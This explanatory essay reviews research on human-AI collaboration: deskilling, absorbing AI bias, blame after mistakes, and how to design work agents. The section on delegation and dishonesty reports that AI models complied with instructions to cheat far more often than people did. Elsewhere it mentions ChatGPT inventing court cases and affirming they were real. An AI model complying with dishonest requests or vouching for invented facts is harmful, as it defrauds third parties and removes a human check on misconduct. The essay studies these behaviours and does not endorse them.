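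The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Their median age was 59, down from 62, and the researchers adjusted for age only by whether a patient was over or under 60. They also did not know why more than a third of patients were examined. However, more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas.

The results from days with the AI add to the doubt. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, less than the 28.4 per cent they found before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a summary of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Either the doctors had lost enough skill to cancel out the AI's help, or something else was lowering detection whether or not they used the AI.

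The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female doctors. Among the fourteen men it dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as would happen if those clinics had started with a few unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per patient did not change.

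If the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. Doctors could perhaps correct a lapse of attention much faster than relearn how to recognise an adenoma.

The study also raises a problem for measuring augmentation. In the months after the AI arrived, doctors using it did about 3 points better than doctors working without it, but about 3 points worse than doctors had done in the months before. A trial whose comparison group has become used to working with AI may therefore make the AI look more helpful than it is. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

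### Programmers learning a new library

Evidence on whether AI keeps people from learning new skills is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who learns with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

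The programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it 67 per cent, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39), although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant and so lost much of the time it could have saved.

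The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and had to work out the causes themselves. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but it is directly relevant to oversight because a person who checks an AI's code needs to be good at debugging.

From screen recordings, the researchers sorted the AI users into six groups.

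| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
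| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

People in the last three groups scored about as well as the programmers without AI, or better. The group that asked only about concepts took little longer than the group that handed everything to the AI. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so scores seem to depend on thinking about the code.

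The groups are very small, and people chose how to use the AI. A programmer who cares about understanding Trio may ask more questions and would also have learned more without AI. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which leave the programmer even less to do, but they did not test one.

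Some of this knowledge may no longer be worth having. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, while getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. This is reasonable if they can direct an agent well without knowing the language it writes in, but if they need that knowledge to notice the agent's mistakes, they are losing part of the skill their new job requires.

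### When the AI does the practice

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues followed 994 high-school students through a term of mathematics. An unrestricted assistant based on GPT-4 improved students' performance in practice sessions by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without AI they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had the assistant. A version designed to protect learning improved practice performance by 127 per cent and reduced the later harm. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that an assistant can avoid harming students' learning without helping them learn more.

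Much shorter exposure can have a similar effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the larger of the two experiments on fractions, people worked through problems with or without GPT-5 until the researchers removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the AI got 71 per cent right, against 77 per cent for those who had worked without it. In a reading test, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent, and people who had lost the AI also skipped more questions (8 per cent against 1 per cent).

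Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the AI users had probably missed practice on problems that were getting harder, or lost patience when the help disappeared. They also had no money at stake to keep them trying. The 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65 per cent right. Those who had asked for hints got 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Here too, people chose how to use the AI, so the comparison does not prove that hints are harmless.

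In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles. Some could ask an AI to reveal one correct position at a time, losing a fraction of a point for each request. The researchers varied this deduction to influence how much people used the AI. Everyone got faster with practice. People without AI improved by 1.95 correct positions a minute, those with the larger deduction by 1.66 and those with the smaller deduction by 1.32, though the evidence for these differences is weak. People who worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help tended to improve more. After the researchers accounted for this, improvement was not linked to how often people asked.

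A stronger test is to change how people use the AI and see whether they learn more. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026) had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request. Between problems, some AI users saw a message about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The message halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of solving problems in a later test without AI by about 50 per cent. Offering more points for working with less help had no detectable effect on requests for full answers or on test performance. The researchers assigned the message at random, so the result supports the idea that handing over the work impairs learning, but the message may also have made people try harder in the test.

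Some results suggest instead that AI can help people learn. In an experiment by Kestin and colleagues, which *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* also describes, physics students learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than from an active-learning class, at least when tested immediately. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that people who had solved a work problem with AI kept some of their advantage when they answered follow-up questions without it, and that the less educated made modest gains. But the questions were about the same problem, so people could have done well by remembering the AI's answer. Maier and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of coding studies in which generative AI raised productivity but had no significant effect on learning.

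Longer-term studies of real use are mostly discouraging, but they establish cause less firmly than experiments can. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and links generative AI to less study time and less knowledge. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement for most of them, but not for those who reached elite contests. Perhaps the elite programmers used AI to practise harder, or perhaps they would have improved quickly under almost any conditions.

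*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview, describes people's later ability to work without AI as unchanged or reduced, depending on how they work with it. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves a general decline in learning. That seems right. For employers, the experiments are more informative about new staff than experienced staff, because most experiments tested people who still had something to practise or learn.

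### Absorbing an AI's bias

A person can keep their skills and still start making an AI's mistakes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but the first 50 participants answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time.

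The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it answered "sad" for 65 per cent of new sets. It amplified the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the faces don't reliably predict what people will say, a program can predict more accurately by favouring the more common answer. To test this explanation, the researchers trained the program on random answers, 53 per cent of them "sad", and it then answered "sad" every time.

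Another 50 people judged 300 sets of faces. After each answer, they saw the program's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers showed almost no bias at the start, but in the last 50 sets, 61 per cent of them were "sad". People had learned the program's bias and were applying it before they saw its answer.

A second task shows that people can pick up good judgement in the same way. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, and saw an algorithm's estimate only after giving their own. When the algorithm was accurate, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. When it overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates rose by about 2 points. In follow-up experiments with longer exposure to a single algorithm, both effects were larger and grew over time. An accurate AI can therefore make someone better at judging, and so at checking, without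 any instruction.

People also picked up bias from a commercial product. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men 85 per cent of the time. Participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, and they picked white men 32 per cent of the time before seeing these pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. The share did not rise among people who looked at abstract patterns instead. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these changes last.

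### Does the label affect what people absorb?

In the face task, Glickman and Sharot also varied what they told people about where the answers came from. Some saw the program's answers but believed they came from another participant, and others saw a participant's answers but believed they came from an AI.

| Real source | Stated source | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Average rise in "sad" answers |
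|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Person | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Person | Person | 11% | 0.9 points |

Whether people changed an answer on the spot depended far more on what they were told the source was than on what it actually was. Both the stated and the actual source affected how much bias people absorbed over time, though the evidence for the stated source is weaker there. People absorbed the most bias from a biased program labelled "AI".

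This experiment compared an "AI" with a "person", not a "tool" with a "teammate". None of the other learning experiments described here varied the role label or humanlike design either, so they are evidence about using AI, not about presenting it as a teammate. People deferred less to the person than to the AI, but this doesn't show that an AI presented as a colleague would have less influence. The person was an anonymous participant, while the AI had been "trained to perform the task". An AI colleague with a job title and six months of good reviews might have more influence than either.

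### Would people notice the change?

People who notice their skill or judgement slipping can do something about it, but they don't always notice. Participants in the dots experiment thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. Maier and colleagues report that the high-school students with the unrestricted assistant did not recognise that it had harmed their later performance. In Shen and Tamkin's study, by contrast, programmers with AI rated their learning lower than those without it, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

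A widely cited but hard-to-interpret survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers how they used generative AI in their jobs. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) notes that the workers also described putting effort into checking the AI's responses and fitting them into their work. These findings are all self-reported, and people may be poor judges of how critically they think. The link between confidence in the AI and less critical thinking may also be harmless, if people trust the AI most on easy tasks that need little thought. The survey did not test whether anyone's ability had changed.

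An employer cannot rely on finished work to reveal a decline either. When Wu and colleagues predicted people's speed without the AI from their speed with it, the predictions were too high for those who had asked for help. A charity that wants to know whether its treasurer can still catch mistakes would have to see some work done without the AI, such as a few budget estimates each year. It should compare those estimates with actual spending, because a treasurer who agrees with the AI may only have learned its errors.

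## Who is held responsible when a person and an AI get something wrong?

A treasurer who can no longer spot an AI's mistakes may still have to answer for them. Being responsible for a mistake can mean deserving blame for it, owing people an explanation, or having to pay for the damage. When someone works alone, all three usually fall on that person. For example, a bookkeeper who carelessly adds up a column wrong deserves the blame, has to explain the error and may lose their job. When an AI has done part of the work, one person may get the blame while another pays for the damage, and perhaps nobody deserves the blame.

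### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument that a machine can do harm for which nobody is responsible. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does only if they are able to predict its behaviour.
2. Nobody can fully predict the behaviour of a machine that learns.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of the things that learning machines do.

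An ordinary program follows instructions that people wrote, so an investigator can trace a harmful result to a bad instruction or to misuse. A neural network adjusts millions of internal values to fit its training examples, and no programmer chooses those values. Matthias thought it unrealistic for society to give up such machines, and concluded that society would face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

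The usual reply rejects the first step of the argument. A bank that lets a learning system assess loan applications can foresee that the system will wrongly reject some applicants, even if it cannot say in advance which ones. It can also look for patterns in the rejections and decide not to use the system. If the bank deploys the system, it chooses to take a known risk. One version of this reply adds that a machine has no right of its own to act and acts only on authority lent by a user, who therefore accepts responsibility before the machine does anything. Some researchers compare users to animal handlers, who are responsible for animals they cannot fully predict.

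The reply to Matthias is strongest on compensation. He claimed that makers and operators could be neither morally responsible nor liable, but the law often makes people pay for harm they did not foresee. For example, a delivery company generally has to compensate someone injured by its driver's carelessness, even if it chose and trained the driver well.

It is weaker on blame. Suppose the bank tests its system thoroughly, and the system later treats some applicants unfairly in a way that no reasonable test would have caught. The bank can still explain what happened and compensate them, but it is hard to say what the bank did wrong. Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame in such a case. The same is true of some accidents that don't involve AI, such as an unprecedented flood destroying a well-built bridge.

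According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Matthias's responsibility gap is a matter of degree, so the less people can control a machine, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This is easier to defend than the claim that responsibility disappears. It also gives people little excuse for using today's assistants carelessly, since anyone who uses a language model at work should know that it makes mistakes.

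### Blaming the nearest person

When a person and an AI get something wrong, people often quickly find someone to blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame tends to fall on the human operator closest to an accident, even if that person had little control over the automated system. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

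In one of Elish's cases, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The car was a Volvo, and its own emergency braking system would probably have stopped it in time, but that system was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

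Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver could be charged. Federal investigators did not publish a preliminary account of the software failures until two months later. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver was partly to blame, because police found that she had probably been streaming a television show, and an attentive driver might have braked. But Elish argues that Uber had given her a job people do badly. People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to lose attention, and then have only seconds to understand an emergency. Uber chose to rely on such a person and to do without the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. However, Elish does not offer a way to measure how much control each party had,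 so the idea of a crumple zone can help identify when blame is unfairly divided, but not how to divide it fairly.

The operator does not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish infers that crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident. Her cases also suggest that crumple zones form more easily when the operator had a visible chance to act, even a poor one.

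The rule for when checking is worth the effort helps explain why this kind of blame does little good. Suppose the charity's AI now produces calculations so long that the treasurer would find only 2 per cent of its serious errors. As before, the draft has a 20 per cent chance of containing such an error, and checking takes £60 of the treasurer's time. Even if an error would cost the treasurer £10,000, checking is worth only 0.2 × 0.02 × £10,000 = £40, so the treasurer has no reason to check. A harsher penalty would mostly make the treasurer suffer more for errors that still got through. To protect the charity, someone would have to make the errors easier to find.

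### Sharing blame with an AI partner

Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their press coverage. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments testing whether people hold someone more responsible when that person's partner is an AI. Earlier research had found that people were ready to blame AI for its errors, but mostly when it acted separately from a person.

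In four studies, people read about a bank employee and a partner who handled loan applications as a team. The partner was randomly assigned to be either a human colleague or an AI system. Participants then learned that an investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, but not which member had caused it. They divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the employee was entirely responsible. Some participants imagined being the employee, and others judged someone else.

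| Study | People | Mistake | Employee judged | With a human partner | With an AI partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 40.8 | 47.8 | +7.0 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial details | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 | +13.2 |
| 2 | (same) | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 | +11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans too large to repay | Themselves | 48.5 | 58.9 | +10.4 |
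| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 45.3 | 55.6 | +10.3 |
| 4 | (same) | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 | +9.0 |

In every comparison, the employee got more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI. The paper's overview gives the largest difference as 14 points, but the averages in its detailed results are 13 points apart, which fits its statistical tests. The seriousness of the mistake had little effect. An employee whose team had falsified clients' finances got about the same share of responsibility as one whose team had mixed up file numbers.

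In the fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues, people assigned themselves about 9 points less blame than they assigned to someone else in the same position, whether the partner was a person or an AI. Having an AI partner raised their own share by about as much as this self-protection lowered it. Nyilasy and colleagues describe the effect as strong enough to overcome self-protection, but the study supports the more modest description that it offset self-protection without removing it. Participants also risked nothing by accepting blame, because the bank in the scenario was imaginary.

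On average, participants gave the AI between 35 and 52 of the 100 points for responsibility, but they disagreed a great deal. In the first study, the answers from people with an AI partner were more spread out than random slider placements would have been. Many people must have put most of the responsibility on one partner or the other, so the average of 47.8 does not mean that the typical participant thought the two were about equally at fault.

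### Why the person might get more of the blame

The proposed cause is perceived autonomy, or how free someone seems to be to choose what they do. We blame an employee less for following strict orders than for acting on their own judgement. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as working within limits that others have set, so they assume the human partner was free to question or overrule it.

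In the second study, participants compared the two team members' autonomy on sliders like those they had used for responsibility. The employee scored about 71 with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. In a statistical model, this difference accounted for 44 per cent of the effect on responsibility. But the researchers did not vary how much autonomy the AI had, and participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Someone who had just blamed the employee might rate the employee as more autonomous to be consistent.

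The fourth study tested whether people blame the AI less because it seems to have less of a mind. Participants did rate the AI lower than a colleague on abilities such as making plans and telling right from wrong, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that the division depends on autonomy rather than mind. However, no study measured both autonomy and mind, and the studies did not test the two explanations equally. The autonomy sliders compared the same two parties as the responsibility sliders, which would tend to make the answers match, whereas participants rated the partner's mind by itself on a seven-point scale.

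All the scenarios were about bank loans, and the participants came from one online panel. The researchers did not preregister the studies, so there is no public record of the analyses they planned before seeing the data. The effect appeared in all four studies, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is much less certain how people would respond after a real mistake, with a manager asking questions.

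The most important limitation for understanding blame is that the slider only let participants divide responsibility between the employee and the AI. They could not assign any to the bank that chose the AI, the managers who designed the workflow or the company that built the system. Participants may have moved the slider towards the employee because the employee was the only human they could choose. If so, they were blaming people in general for the AI's mistake, and the study's design created a moral crumple zone.

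These results and those of Wiles and colleagues could both be true of the same person, even though they seem to conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Wiles and colleagues found that some managers felt less accountable when a draft came from an "AI employee" than when it came from an AI tool, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. For example, a treasurer might accept 70 per cent of the responsibility for a bad budget made with an AI tool, 60 per cent if the charity called the AI its budget officer, and 50 per cent if a human colleague had shared the work.

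The managers affected by the "AI employee" label took more responsibility for a human employee's draft than for an AI tool's, the opposite of what the treasurer example suggests. Perhaps this is because a manager is supposed to answer for a subordinate's work, while the partners at the imaginary bank seemed to be equals. If so, an employer who wants to predict how staff will divide blame would have to consider who reports to whom, as well as what the AI is called.

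### Asking for a result without saying how

Delegating to an AI can also make it easier to do something wrong on purpose. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

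In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways.

| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 2, report 2" | about 75% |
| The participant chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
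| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the same money as someone who writes "if 2, report 6", but without explicitly telling the machine to lie.

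The figure of 15 per cent exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have had a one in seven chance (about 14 per cent) of counting as honest. The main findings held when the researchers also compared the numbers actually reported, so the vaguer instructions did lead to more cheating. But some people in the bottom row may have wanted only a compromise between two goals, without thinking through what that meant for a die roll.

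This experiment poses a problem for Matthias's first step. If people are responsible only for what they can predict, they can reduce their responsibility by keeping their instructions vague. It seems more reasonable to hold someone responsible for setting a goal that a machine could best reach by cheating, especially if that person keeps the profit. This issue will come up more often as people delegate more goals to AI agents.

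Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for detectably more of it from the AI than from the human. This makes it doubtful that using a machine made people less honest in the earlier studies. The vague instructions in those studies may have mattered more. People might have cheated just as much if they could set a dial for a human assistant, but the researchers did not test that.

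Köbis and colleagues report that people told to cheat as much as possible complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time across the die game and a similar tax game, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models' compliance more than a general reminder about honesty did. But a company could not easily write such a ban for every task in advance.

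The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all at least two years old by late 2026, so the rates may differ for current assistants. Still, the results suggest that an organisation can lose a safeguard when it replaces a junior employee with software. A clerk can refuse a dishonest manager's request to falsify a loan application. If an AI does the clerk's job and complies, the manager has one fewer person to persuade, and nobody else may know about the request.

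### Who has to pay

A customer who wants compensation needs a defendant with money and legal duties, and an AI has neither. The Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt directly with this point in a small case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days after the airline issued a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and then applied. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

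Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on that site. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

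The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not need to decide whether the airline could have predicted the chatbot's answer. This is the reply to Matthias in legal form, since the fault lay in how the company ran the system and not in a particular sentence. The ruling has limited weight, however. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Air Canada also did not explain its argument about the chatbot or submit the contract terms it relied on, so a company with a fuller defence might do better elsewhere.

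In professional work, responsibility usually falls on the person who signs the document. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document that cited fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the reply that they were. The judge saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The lawyers had made things worse by standing by the cases after the court questioned them.

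Courts in several countries have since penalised lawyers for similar filings. In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales considered the case of a solicitor who had relied on a client's AI research. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The solicitor had not used the AI but had submitted the citations, and the court referred the matter to the profession's regulator. The court also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such mistakes, so it did not hold only the individual lawyer responsible for preventing them.

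These lawyers were not in a moral crumple zone. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes and will almost certainly find out if it doesn't exist, so the threat of a fine gives lawyers a good reason to check. The same threat would be much less useful against a loan officer who sees only an applicant's score and cannot tell how the system calculated it.

### Human oversight in the European Union

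The European Union's AI Act tries to give such a person real control. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text current to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

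These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 set new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, which the National Law Review says include employment, education and credit assessment;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank in the EU could therefore install a loan system in 2026 and run it for years without having to meet Article 14, as long as it made no significant changes to the design.

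Whether Article 14 will prevent moral crumple zones depends on how companies apply it. It is based on the idea that a person needs information and authority to oversee a machine, and the safety driver in Tempe had only part of what she needed. But knowing about automation bias does not ensure that people resist it, and even the circuit-board inspectors who tried hard missed defects. A company could train its staff about automation bias, give them a stop button and a hundred decisions to make an hour, and then blame them when something went wrong.

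The Act also places its duties mainly on the organisations that supply and use AI systems, not on the employee who monitors them. This resembles *Moffatt* but differs from the imaginary bank, where participants could blame only the employee or the AI. If a real bank's loan system discriminated, rejected applicants would normally sue the bank, and the employee would seldom have enough money to be worth suing.

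The employee could still lose the most. After paying the applicants, the bank itself would decide whom to discipline. If managers reason as Nyilasy and colleagues' participants did, they may assume that the employee was free to overrule the AI and punish the employee for not doing so. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record each time someone overrides a system and to analyse the pattern. If the record also included what the employee could see and how long they had to decide, it would give them some evidence that they were allowed to overrule the AI but had no realistic chance to do so.

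## Should AI be designed as a teammate, an assistant or a tool?

A record of overrides helps an employee only after something has gone wrong. Designers can act earlier by deciding what an AI may do alone and when it must stop and ask. People who want AI to be a tool, an assistant or a teammate disagree partly about those decisions and partly about words. Having them all design the same system makes it easier to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

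Suppose a food wholesaler receives about 200 invoices a day and wants an AI agent to handle them overnight, while the people who placed the orders are asleep. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery record, then schedules the payment. One night in January it receives two awkward invoices. One is from a regular dairy supplier for £18,000, which matches the order, but it gives a new bank account. The dairy may have changed banks, or a criminal may be impersonating it. The other, for 400 crates of ice cream, matches an order in the name of a buyer who left the company in October.

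### High automation with high control

*Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) summarises Ben Shneiderman's 2020 argument that automation and human control are independent dimensions, and that the safest and most reliable systems have a high level of both. Shneiderman, the computer scientist behind the "supertool", rejects the single scale engineers have often used, on which each step towards automation takes away some human control. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the subject, previews the picture and can delete the result.

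Shneiderman resists calling AI a teammate or partner because he thinks computers should support what people do. In 2022 he offered designers four other models, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes:

- supertools, which amplify what a user intends, show plenty of information and let the user undo actions;
- tele-bots, which a person operates from a distance, for high-stakes work;
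- active appliances, which carry out standardised tasks by themselves;
- control centres, from which people oversee automated systems, inspect their records and intervene.

All four are meant to make clear who is responsible. According to the paper, Shneiderman's approach allows teammate metaphors as long as people keep the final authority, so he is less opposed to the other side than the slogans suggest.

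On this view, the wholesaler's agent is an active appliance with a control centre. The finance manager sets the rules in advance. The agent must hold any payment to a new bank account, and the bank releases nothing until 9 a.m., so the manager can still cancel a payment that morning. The agent therefore holds the dairy payment, even though nobody was watching at 2 a.m. This is a good reason to think that software can work alone for hours without being a colleague.

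The ice cream still gets through because nobody wrote a rule about orders from former employees. People can control only what they foresee and review only what they have time for. As an agent takes over more decisions that need judgement, people must either spend longer reviewing those decisions or control fewer of them. Shneiderman is right that designers can often increase automation and control together, but they must trade one for the other when people lack the foresight and time to keep up.

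Another problem with the tool model, according to *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), is that an organisation using AI as a powerful tool assumes that all its functions are reliable, and so has no routines to make up for its mistakes. Language models, unlike calculators, are not reliable enough for that assumption. The paper recommends combining the tool model with ways for people to communicate about the AI and get explanations from it.

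### Etzioni's objection and the assistant

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, objects to calling AI a "partner" because the word anthropomorphises it. In *Can AI Make the Team?*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that people have to consider a human partner's feelings, but with AI only the answers matter. He wants people to treat AI as a powerful tool whose input they consider carefully. He has seen AI influence criminal sentencing too much and doctors discount it too readily.

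Etzioni calls this a tool, but a system that supplies input for a person to accept or reject is closer to an assistant. The wholesaler could build one by having the agent prepare all 200 payments overnight for someone to approve or reject in the morning. At a minute per invoice, the review would take three hours and twenty minutes, and the person would be strongly tempted to approve the last hundred unread. In practice, an assistant leaves decisions to a person only if that person has time to make them.

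The claim that only the AI's answers matter also suits a chatbot better than an agent. If the agent has already paid the dairy, the wholesaler needs to know what it did and whether anyone can reverse it. Etzioni himself raises reversibility, using the example of an AI charging someone's credit card. His worry about anthropomorphism has some support, since some managers checked work less carefully when they thought it came from an "AI employee". That is a reason to avoid the label, but it doesn't settle how the agent should coordinate with the wholesaler's staff.

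### What a teammate would add

A human clerk who noticed the ice cream order would message the former buyer's replacement, warn the warehouse and leave a note for the finance manager. An agent could do the same only if it knew who now does the buyer's job, what each person already knows and who needs to be told first. *Human-AI teaming* lists such abilities, including observing a colleague's state, sharing information and asking for help. It describes keeping track of what each person knows as a challenging goal for an AI.

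This is the best argument for designing agents as teammates. A system that acts unprompted, over many hours and among several people, has to do more than give good answers. If the agent holds back the dairy's payment, it needs to tell the buyer before the dairy rings to complain, and tell the finance manager that £18,000 is still in the account. If a corrected invoice arrives at 4 a.m., the agent has to revise its 2 a.m. plan. Staff must also be able to question it in the morning. Etzioni warns that an AI's explanation can differ from the process that produced its answer, so the wholesaler should also keep a log of what the agent read and did.

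An AI teammate does not need to resemble a person. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* states that seeing AI as a prospective teammate does not imply humanlike agency, but does require clear lines of authority and responsibility. Richter and Schwabe (2025) argue that an AI can be a team member without the shared understanding that people have.

Those who favour designing AI as a tool can reply that each of these abilities is an ordinary software requirement. A calendar program can notify six people that a meeting has moved without being designed as a teammate. The wholesaler could likewise specify whom the agent must notify, what it must hold and what it must record without using the word "team". This reply works well for sharing information, where the two sides mostly want the same software.

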